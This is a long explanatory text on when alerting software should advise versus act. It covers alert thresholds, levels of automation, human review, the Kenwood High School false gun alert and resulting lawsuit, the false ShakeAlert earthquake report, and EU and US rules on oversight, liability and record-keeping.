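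The exact threshold depends on the loss from one more false alarm. In the 0.3 row, residents act on 91% of alerts, so the unnecessary response causes a loss of 0.91 on average. The false alarm also makes residents ignore another 0.1% of the 80 correct alerts and the 90 false ones. Ignoring a correct alert loses 10 and ignoring a false one saves 1, so this adds 0.001 × (800 − 90), or 0.71, for a total loss of 1.62. One more correct alert prevents an average loss of 0.91 × 10, or 9.1. The threshold is therefore 1.62 / (1.62 + 9.1), or about 0.15 instead of 0.09.

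The evidence does not yet establish the figure of 0.1 points. If the true figure is zero, as the surveys by Lim and colleagues might suggest, the cost rule needs no correction. Trainor and colleagues cite research linking both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the National Weather Service, so a higher threshold could, by missing more events, lose some of the compliance it was meant to protect. Reducing false alarms does not necessarily restore trust either. According to Lim and colleagues, a lower rate of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance in the road-salting experiment.

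Over-reliance also affects where the threshold should be set. If the people who check alerts accept wrong ones, more of the false alarms lead to unnecessary action, which is a reason to raise the threshold. There is reason to lower it if people stop looking for danger when the system gives no alert, because a missed event then does more harm. An operator therefore has to record what people do after each alert, as well as whether the alert was correct.

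Sending each alert only to the people at risk means fewer false alarms per person, which avoids some of the harm without changing the threshold. Residents lose trust because of the false alarms they receive themselves, so 207 false alarms spread over 50 towns should do less damage than 207 in one town.

### A probability, several levels or a single alert

A yes-or-no alert is quick to understand, but it looks like a failed prediction whenever nothing happens. An alert that gives a 30% chance of ice doesn't look wrong after a night without ice, since most nights with that forecast should stay free of ice.

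Showing a probability together with a recommendation has the best experimental support. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a laboratory game in which players received forecasts and chose whether to take a protective action. Firm advice was better than probabilities at persuading them to carry on as normal, but worse at persuading them to act. Firm advice to act was also more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect, because it implied a certainty the forecast did not have. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the benefit of both. Explaining how the recommendation followed from the risk, without giving the probability, helped little.

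The road-salting experiment, with 354 participants, had a similar result. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that warnings worked best when they included the probability.

Using several alert levels is a compromise, since people can learn what "high" means more easily than what 30% means. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends presenting volcano alerts as signs of elevated risk, as fire-danger ratings do, rather than as predictions of an eruption. This proposal is sensible, but it is not an experimental result.

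In the Swedish ambulance trial, the software marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was low. The high-confidence choices were right 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Displaying a confidence level is not enough if people have no rule for treating the levels differently. The agency could, for example, have told dispatchers to follow red marks by default and discuss orange ones with a nurse.

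The laboratory results apply best to people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly and have time to read a number, such as road managers or duty officers. The participants made hypothetical decisions about salting roads and faced no danger themselves. For an earthquake alert that leaves ten seconds to take cover, a single instruction is still better, because reading a probability would take time that people need to get under a desk.

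## Where advising ends and acting begins

Whether a system advises or acts depends on the action in question. ShakeAlert acts autonomously when it sends an earthquake alert, because no person approves the alert first, but it only advises the people who receive it, since they are free to ignore it. California's fire-detection software likewise acts autonomously when it messages a dispatcher, but only advises on sending a fire engine.

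### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided the range between human and computer control into ten levels. Engineers still use the scale, for example in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a person does everything |
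| 2 | Offers a set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts without involving a person at all |

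The line between advisory and autonomous systems falls between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the action goes ahead if nobody does anything.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues divided the work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a tool for executive coaches that has level 10 for the first two stages and level 1 for the others. California's cameras have similar levels at each stage.

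Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that the scale treats automation and human control as opposites, when a good design can have a lot of both. Earthquake alerts support this view, because people can't approve each alert but can set the thresholds beforehand and repair faulty sensors. A higher level of automation isn't necessarily better. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) recommends choosing the level to suit the task, the users and the circumstances.

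### Four hard cases

A recommendation that takes effect unless someone objects is an autonomous action, even though it looks like advice. The difference between this and requiring approval shows when the reviewer is busy. Suppose software sends a fire engine ten minutes after each detection unless a reviewer objects. If the reviewer can clear 12 cases an hour and receives 10, as in the earlier queue, the engine leaves before the reviewer has reached a verdict in about 72% of cases. Even at 6 cases an hour, this happens in 37% of them. If the engines needed approval instead, the same cases would still be waiting after ten minutes, including the real fires. A backlog causes unwanted actions under a veto rule and delays under an approval rule, so the operator has to decide which is worse.

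In aircraft, delay is clearly worse. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* reports that automatic collision avoidance, which takes control if the pilot does not, is replacing systems that only warned pilots about the ground ahead. The paper places this at level 7, although it resembles level 6 because the pilot has a chance to react first.

When a trigger is agreed in advance, people make the decision months before the case arises. Nepal's readiness trigger was autonomous because it released money without anyone judging whether the particular flood warranted it, even though people made the transfer. The action trigger was not autonomous, because it also required an alert from the national department. An autonomous trigger can be a good one, since the people who agreed on it had time to argue, but they gave up the chance to respond to anything they had not foreseen.

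A public alert that people obey at once is formally advisory, since each person chooses whether to take cover. But someone with seven seconds and no other information cannot filter out a false alarm, so for preventing errors the alert is effectively autonomous. A human sender can also be wrong. In January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly warned people by phone, television and radio of an incoming ballistic missile, HSToday reports.

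A person who approves everything turns a level 5 system into an autonomous one. An operator can't detect this from the approval rate alone. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches eight approves 99.2%, and one who never looks approves 100%. The operator could tell the two apart by adding 20 recommendations known to be wrong, because the careful reviewer would reject about 16 and the other would reject none. Giving reviewers evidence instead of a recommendation may also help. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) cites Miller's argument that systems that give recommendations can hamper people's ability to decide, compared with systems that provide information.

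### Silence as a decision

Even a system at level 4 can be said to act alone whenever it sends no alert. The argument has four premises:

1. Staff receive only the cases that score above the alert threshold.
2. Nobody can decide on a case they do not know about.
3. If nobody decides, no help goes out, which does harm when the event is real.
4. The score determines which cases fall below the threshold.

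For those cases, the system's output settles the outcome without a person's decision, which makes the system autonomous.

The obvious objection is that a camera that sends no alert leaves everyone in the same position as before it was installed, because dispatchers can still open the camera feeds and the public can still call 911. In 2024, California's fire agency learned of most fires without the cameras.

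But people may not look at the images available to them. Viewing California's 7 million daily images for one second each would take 243 people a full eight-hour shift every day. The objection holds only if a case has another route to a person and people still use that route. A fire near a town has such a route. If software cleared breast scans with no human reader, as in the Norwegian simulation, a woman whose cancer it missed might have no other route until she developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

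An advisory system that stays silent when a prediction falls below the alert threshold is not quite acting alone, because somebody chose that threshold or left the default in place. Its silence is more like a trigger agreed in advance, where the action is to do nothing. But people who negotiate a flood trigger know they are making a decision, whereas an operator who sets an alert threshold may be thinking only about the alerts.

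### Checking the silent cases

One remedy is to have staff check a random sample of the cases below the threshold. In the invented month of 1,000 smoke patches, an alert threshold of 0.3 leaves 830 patches unseen, and 20 of them are fires. Checking 83 of those 830 patches at random would find two fires on average, but could easily find none or five.

Staff would find more fires by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. Of the 830 patches, 130 scored 0.1 and include 13 fires, while 700 scored 0.01 and include seven. Checking 63 patches from the first group and 20 from the second would find six or seven fires on average. Staff would scale up the results for each group separately to estimate the total. They should keep checking some of the lowest scores, because the software may score an unfamiliar kind of fire near zero.

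Sampling takes a lot of work when events are very rare. If one in 7,000 images that raised no alert showed a fire, staff would have to look at about 21,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. They would have less to check if they started from fires that people had phoned in and looked up whether a camera had each fire in view and what score it received. This misses fires that nobody reported, so a small random sample is still useful. Both checks measure how often the system fails, but they do little about the fires it has already missed.

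Gun-detection software can't raise an alert where no camera is looking. In January 2025 a 17-year-old killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, raised no alert. The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to WPLN News. Omnilert denied that the software had malfunctioned and told CNN, in a story carried by ABC 17 News, that a camera has to be able to see a gun to detect it. That may be true, but people in the building received no alert, just as they would have if the software had seen the gun and given it a low score. Operators should therefore tell staff which areas the system does not cover and when it is not running.

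### A system that may escalate but not reject

Another remedy is to give the system authority in one direction only. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes that software for prioritizing humanitarian aid may put people in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. The software ranks households and plans within a budget, while a person judges the cases, sets the ranking weights and can ask why a household ranks where it does.

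The rule exists because a family loses its aid if the software rejects it by mistake, whereas queuing a household by mistake only wastes somebody's trip. Mistaken rejections are common. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, it excluded 53% of those eligible. A conventional means test would have excluded about 37%, but Togo lacked the household register that the test required.

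However, a ranking can deny people aid even if nobody rejects them. Suppose 2,900 of 10,000 households are eligible and reviewers have time to see 2,900. If the ranking is as accurate as Togo's, the reviewers will reach 1,363 eligible households, and the other 1,537 will be left waiting without aid. The rule therefore needs a deadline for a person to review every case, or at least some review time reserved for randomly chosen low-ranked households. Nowak does not regard human oversight as a guarantee either, and has so far trained the model only on simulated data.

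Fire agencies can apply the same rule by letting software alert a dispatcher but never dismiss a caller's report. Staff in Santa Barbara County followed this rule when they checked a report of a burning boat.

One-sided authority makes sense if a mistaken escalation does little harm, such as causing a wasted trip. A mistaken escalation that brings armed police can do a great deal of harm.

### Kenwood High School

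Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland also use Omnilert's software, which searches camera images for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports figures from the state's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the software's flags, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the schools over two years required notifying the police, so fewer than one flag in 2,500 did. Not all the others were mistakes, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

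The following timeline for 20 October 2025 comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, with details from two reports by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet.

- 7:04 p.m.: The software had flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School. Omnilert's staff thought the image showed a gun and forwarded it. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.
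- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal, who had opened the alert from a text message and had not noticed the cancellation, called the school's police officer. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers drew their guns on the student, handcuffed him and searched him. He says they found only a bag of Doritos.

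The software made a mistake, and the first reviewers to check the image made the same one. A second group corrected it within two minutes, but the correction did not reach everyone who could act on the alert. The inspector general found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause users to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police said the school grounds were clear.

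The principal's role was also unclear. A principal who receives a gun alert can still act on it by phone, even though the school system says that principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes". The school system's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, and clarified only later that week that administrators should work directly with the central security staff, The Banner reported at the time.

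Each additional recipient of an alert raises the chance that someone will miss its cancellation and act on it. If 15 people each have a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is 14%. In Charles County, Maryland, Omnilert's alerts go only to the security team, whose director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts". The director reported no false positives, but the county's school system is much smaller than Baltimore County's.

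The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, viewing alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and training staff twice a year. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's warning that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Before sending armed officers, the precinct could therefore ask whether the safety team has confirmed the alert. Four students later sued, and their complaint also points to gaps in how officials communicated the cancellation, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

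The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student is Black, and his grandfather disputes the finding. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no one can determine from a finding about the software.

### The earthquake that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS traced the report to five seismometers near the California border. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data processing centres. A fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software processed the five signals as one earthquake, and its safeguards against such signals did not prevent the false report.

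The estimated magnitude was well above the minimum for every alert channel, so phones received alerts through the federal system, the MyShake app and their own operating systems. Five members of Congress who wrote to USGS about the incident note that alerts reached the San Francisco Bay Area (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to MyShake, this was the first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019.

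An automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025) predicted that shaking would arrive in about 7 seconds in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. The reviewers in Baltimore County were quick, but they took one to two minutes. At that speed, a reviewer would have approved a real alert well after the shaking had reached all three places.

Robert de Groot of USGS said that "nobody dropped the ball", which is fair about the moment of the alert. But people had designed the safeguards and were responsible for the sensors, so they could have prevented the false alarm beforehand. At Kenwood, by contrast, a person could judge the image after the software had made its mistake, but this review required people to pass messages to one another, which created another way for the false alarm to get through.

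### When to wait for a person

Lead time, reversibility and the cost of delay determine whether a person should check first. Let p be the probability that the event is real, F the cost of a false alarm and D the extra loss if a real event has to wait for the check. If the reviewer is always right and costs nothing, waiting is better than acting at once when

(1 − p) × F > p × D.

When a river flood is forecast three days ahead, a half-hour check barely changes the loss, so D is close to zero and waiting is almost always better. For an earthquake, the check uses up the entire warning time, so D equals M, the loss from a missed event. Waiting is then better only if (1 − p) × F > p × M. This is true only when p is below the action threshold and the alert should not go out anyway, so even a perfect reviewer cannot improve an earthquake alert that is worth sending.

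The gun alert is harder. If 1% of forwarded alerts need the police, waiting is better unless the delay does more than 99 times as much harm in a real case as an armed response does in a false one. A two-minute delay in a shooting can be fatal, but an armed stop of an unarmed teenager can also end badly, so people may reasonably disagree about waiting even at that 1% rate. They can avoid part of the choice by splitting the response. Staff could lock the doors while the safety team looks at the image, and officers could start driving if a cancellation would reliably reach them.

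F is lower if someone can undo the action. A person under a desk can get up, and a town can take down its flood barriers, but nobody can undo a search at gunpoint. According to Radio World, nobody can retract a message once broadcasters have sent it over the US Emergency Alert System either, although a correction can follow. Inaction can also be irreversible. An earthquake alert is useless once the shaking has passed, whereas an aid agency can still add a household it left out last month, if somebody notices.

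| Action | Time for a check | If the action is wrong | If the action is late | Safer role for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake alert | Seconds | People take cover for nothing | The warning is useless | Acts without approval |
| Armed response to a gun alert | Perhaps a minute or two | Police may injure or traumatise someone | People may die | Advises a small team, while staff take precautions |
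| Aid for a flood forecast three days ahead | Hours | Less money is left for the next flood | Little is lost at first | Advises, or follows a trigger agreed in advance |
| Refusing a household aid | Days or weeks | A family goes without | Others may wait longer | Queues cases but rejects nobody |

The safer role can vary within a single alert. At the speed implied by ShakeAlert's predictions, shaking from the supposed Nevada earthquake would have taken about 50 seconds to reach Sacramento. That is too little time for a review like the one in Baltimore County, but enough for another automatic check. In a real earthquake, many more seismometers would have recorded the waves within 20 seconds. Waiting for those readings before alerting distant phones could have spared Sacramento this false alert and still allowed about 30 seconds of warning in a real earthquake.

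## Who answers for the outcome

Four students from Kenwood High School are suing the school system, the police and the vendor over the armed search that followed a false gun alert. Such cases are hard to judge because, with an advisory system, several people each control only part of the outcome.

### What each person controls and knows

| Person | Controls | Knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
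| Developer | The training data, the score and what appears on the screen | How the software performed in tests | Local conditions, and how staff use the scores |
| Whoever sets the threshold | Which cases reach a person, and how many | The budget, the staffing and perhaps the costs of each error | Which real events fell below the threshold |
| Reviewer | Whether to confirm or cancel an alert | The case on the screen | The cases that raised no alert |
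| Person who acts | The fire engine, the search or the operation | What is happening on the spot | Where the report came from, and how certain it was |

One person can fill two of these roles. CAL FIRE's staff both review alerts and send engines.

In the invented month of 1,000 smoke patches, an alert threshold of 0.3 means that 80 of the 100 fires reach a reviewer and 20 raise no alert. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of those 80, the agency misses 28 fires. The reviewer never saw 20 of them, and the records will show a reviewer's name only beside the other eight. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would cut the total to about 16, but the reviewer would have 300 alerts to check instead of 170. Whoever set the threshold therefore had more influence on the number of missed fires than the reviewer did.

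### Should the person who decides answer for it?

The traditional view is that the person who makes the decision should answer for its outcome. That person has the last chance to prevent harm, can see details that the software lacks, and can reject its advice. Doctors answer for their treatment decisions even when a laboratory test misled them, because part of their job is to know how far to trust the test. Holding one person responsible is also practical, because when a dozen people share responsibility, none of them may take much care, and an injured person may find nobody to complain to.

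This view is convincing when the person has independent information and time to use it. The doctors in the sepsis experiment had a patient in front of them and had already chosen a dose, so a doctor who accepted an extreme dose that most colleagues would have stopped should have to explain why. A dispatcher who sees only the hazy picture that the software has already analysed has much less basis for questioning the software's prediction.

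In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This would protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open but a light on the control panel suggested to the operators that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had relied on the panel.

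Operators are easy to blame because they are close to the accident and their actions are visible, whereas a designer's choice may have been made years earlier. But some operators could have prevented the harm and didn't, and Elish's argument does not excuse them. A reasonable test is whether a competent person with the same information, time and workload would probably have done better. If so, the operator shares the responsibility, but if most competent people would have failed too, punishing the operator will not prevent the next failure.

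Nor is blame a fixed quantity, so a vendor's negligence does not excuse a careless reviewer, or the other way round.

### Can an oversight rule excuse a bad system?

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the requirement gives governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial software, since a human is supposed to catch its errors. Officials can then promote the software and leave frontline workers to answer for its mistakes.

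Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review both.

People do sometimes correct a bad score, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did. Working without an imperfect system may be worse than using it. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers alone missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, so requiring proof of good oversight before adopting any software could also lead to deaths. For rare disasters, there may never be enough cases to provide such proof.

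These replies weaken the case for banning such systems, but they do not justify a rule that only requires a person to review the output. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable wherever an agency can get it easily, for example by planting known errors in a reviewer's work for a week before launch.

### What makes oversight effective

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

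When alerts arrive faster than a reviewer has time to check them, the manager who chose the threshold and staffing level should answer for the alerts that go unchecked.

Reviewers also need information that the software did not use, or at least a way to judge when its score is unreliable, such as a record of how often similar alerts turned out to be false.

A reviewer with authority over an alert can cancel it in the software and also make a decision that the people responding to it must follow. At Kenwood, the safety officials could cancel the alert, but the principal and the police did not have to follow their decision. A reviewer also needs to be able to reject the software's advice without risking punishment for every rejection that turns out badly.

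Finally, oversight needs a record, so that reviewers can learn from their errors and others can see whether the errors form a pattern.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers and others look for problems across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A reviewer can correct one false alert but may be unable to tell that the software's errors have doubled since a camera upgrade. Someone with access to all the results has to check for such changes, and should be accountable for doing so.

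### The EU's list of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classifies systems with certain listed purposes as high-risk and imposes duties on them. Point 5(d) of the list covers software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients.

An AI system that only advises can still be classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has "no effect" on the classification because it does not change what the system is for. One of the draft's examples is a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition and assists the call-taker, which is high-risk even though the call-taker decides. The Copenhagen software fits this description closely. The Swedish software that marks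 which patient should get the next ambulance also seems to be covered, because it sets a priority.

California's fire cameras would probably fall outside the list if they were in Europe. The draft excludes systems that give early signs of a disaster, unless they are intended to decide when or where to send responders. The camera software locates smoke and leaves the rest to staff. Missing a fire can kill as many people as misjudging an emergency call, so the draft classifies systems more by their purpose than by the harm an error could do.

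The draft classifies two similar wildfire systems differently. Software that predicts how a fire will develop and gives clear recommendations on where to send staff is high-risk, although it only supports human decisions. Software that interprets fire risk in advance, to help decide where to station firefighters, is on the list but exempt, because its task is preparatory and analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. A vendor could describe much the same output either way. The Commission tries to prevent this by saying that providers (the companies that develop such systems or have them developed) cannot earn the exemption just by requiring a human to be involved. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities should be able to request the document, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

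The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as advisory systems do. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

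Knowing about automation bias does not remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a dispatcher has 30 seconds or five minutes per alert. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though a court might interpret "support" to include it.

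These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, but a 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a 12-month delay, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including many medical devices. Either date can apply to triage software, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

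The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals separately with compensation and treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A vendor that kept poor records could therefore have trouble defending itself.

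### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that only supplies a score might seem exempt because its customer makes the decision.

A lender refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023.

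The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. The agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score had been made.

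Such decisions are still lawful if the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes them necessary, or legislation permits them with safeguards. In a February 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning could apply to other scores about people, such as a ranking of households for aid or of patients waiting for an ambulance. It would not apply to a score for a patch of smoke, because that score is not about a person.

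The test depends on what users do with the score, so the same software could count as making automated decisions in one office and not in another. The Copenhagen dispatchers mostly made their own decisions, whereas the Swedish ones usually followed the software, although they would often have chosen the same patient without it. The ruling sets no threshold for how often users must follow the score. An agency that wants to know how much the score affects its decisions should compare those made with and without it, because a high rate of agreement may only mean that staff would have made the same choices anyway.

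### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, the line for medical software depends on whether a professional can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
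- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. An alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, while a program that suggests drugs for a chronic illness and shows the evidence can be exempt. The new version is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

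The line makes sense given the earlier argument about time. If nobody can check the advice before acting on it, someone should check the software before it goes on sale. But the exemption depends only on whether a clinician could review the advice, so clinicians may still rely too heavily on exempt software. The SCHUFA test is stricter in this respect because it depends on how much people actually rely on the score.

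The exemption doesn't cover breast-screening software, however carefully radiologists check it, because the software analyses images. It also doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly, because it applies only to advice for professionals. These rules determine what a company must do before it sells a product, but state courts usually decide who pays for an injury.

### What the Kenwood students allege

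The students sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, has published a summary of the complaint and an announcement with further details, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). The table lists the students' allegations. No court has yet ruled on any of them.

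| Who | Alleged failure |
|---|---|
| Omnilert | Its software reported a 90% probability of a gun, its reviewers missed the mistake, and it provided its services negligently |
| School officials | They knew that the system regularly produced false alerts, but had no adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to one |
| The principal | Sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking that the alert was still active |
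| The police | The school's officer passed the screenshot on, and the responding officers stopped and searched the students unlawfully |

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that school officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The school system describes a protocol in which safety staff validate or cancel each alert and only they notify the police. The dispute may therefore depend on whether the protocol was adequate and whether staff knew it.

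The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Both claims can be true, because software that forwards uncertain cases will produce false alarms, and its design depends on people to stop them. But a vendor that relies on human checks has to make its alerts and cancellations easy for those people to read.

The alleged 90% score also needs explaining. If it were calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun, yet fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the schools required notifying the police. Both figures could be right if most alerts had much lower scores, or if many showed objects such as replicas. Otherwise the score greatly overstated the risk and misled anyone who relied on it. Comparing the scores of past alerts with what each one turned out to show would settle which is true.

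### Was the principal a crumple zone?

The principal is the obvious candidate for the role Elish describes. The principal's duties were unclear, and the cancellation was easy to miss on a phone. The Banner reports that, according to the inspector general, the principal also tried to reach the safety staff. The school system told investigators that it had trained principals in person, but it provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

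On the other hand, more than ten minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call, long enough to look for an update. The principal also chose to involve the police. Judged by what a competent person would have done, this looks like a mistake, though an understandable one that better procedures would probably have prevented.

The responding officers had even less information. If nobody told them the report came from software, they could not allow for its error rate. However, they could see the students for themselves. The students' lawyers argue that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search, and that police should not detain students merely for being near the person in an alert. The software had flagged one student, but the complaint says officers handcuffed and searched all four.

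The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using this or comparable software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. This is close to what Green recommends, since the institution would have to fix its procedures before relying on individuals again. The students' lawyers also recommend logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. Either measure might have prevented the police response in this case.

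### The opposite lawsuit

Omnilert was also sued over an alert that never came. In May 2026, a survivor of the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued the company and the installer, System Integrations. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the suit accuses Omnilert of defective design, failing to warn schools about known limits, and misleading marketing. It accuses the installer of negligence in setting up and positioning the cameras.

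A vendor facing both kinds of lawsuit cannot protect itself just by moving the threshold, because that would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If the gunman in Nashville was too far from the cameras, as Omnilert says, the threshold made no difference there.

The claim about known limits matters most for advisory systems. Even if the software worked as designed, the company could be liable for not telling the school how much it depended on lighting, distance and camera placement. A school that does not know these limits cannot decide where it still needs a guard. If the company disclosed the limits and the school ignored them, the school bears more of the responsibility.

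### The records an answer requires

After a failure, investigators need to establish who could have prevented it, which they can do only if the operator has kept the right records.

The record should state the threshold in force, who approved it and when, and the assumed harm from a false alarm and from a missed event. If an official approved a fire threshold on the basis that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, recording that ratio lets critics dispute it. Otherwise, they can only argue about the one fire that was missed. The record should also include the software version, because an update can change what a score means.

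**The score and its time.** Together with later outcomes, past scores show whether a figure such as 90% deserved anyone's trust.

**What the reviewer saw** includes the image and message as they appeared on the reviewer's device, the time available, and the number of other cases waiting. At Kenwood, a log showing only that the system had sent a cancellation would have made it look as if the principal ignored it. The inspector general's finding about the phone screen supports an explanation kinder to the principal.

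If an agency logs only its reviewers' decisions, the log will document only the reviewers' errors and miss any in cases that were never escalated to them. Even if carefully kept, such a log could worsen the moral crumple zone, in which reviewers take the blame for the system's failures.

Storing every image would be expensive, so an operator could keep all the scores, the images behind every alert and a random sample of the rest. At 100 bytes per entry, the scores for 7 million images a day would fill about 0.7 gigabytes. The images would take 7 terabytes at one megabyte each.

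Records have drawbacks. Employers can use them to watch their staff, and images of students or patients are sensitive. Agencies may also fear that a detailed log will help somebody sue them. Restricting access and setting a deletion date would solve part of these problems, but the date must not come too early. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum may be too short for lawsuits, since the Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the search.
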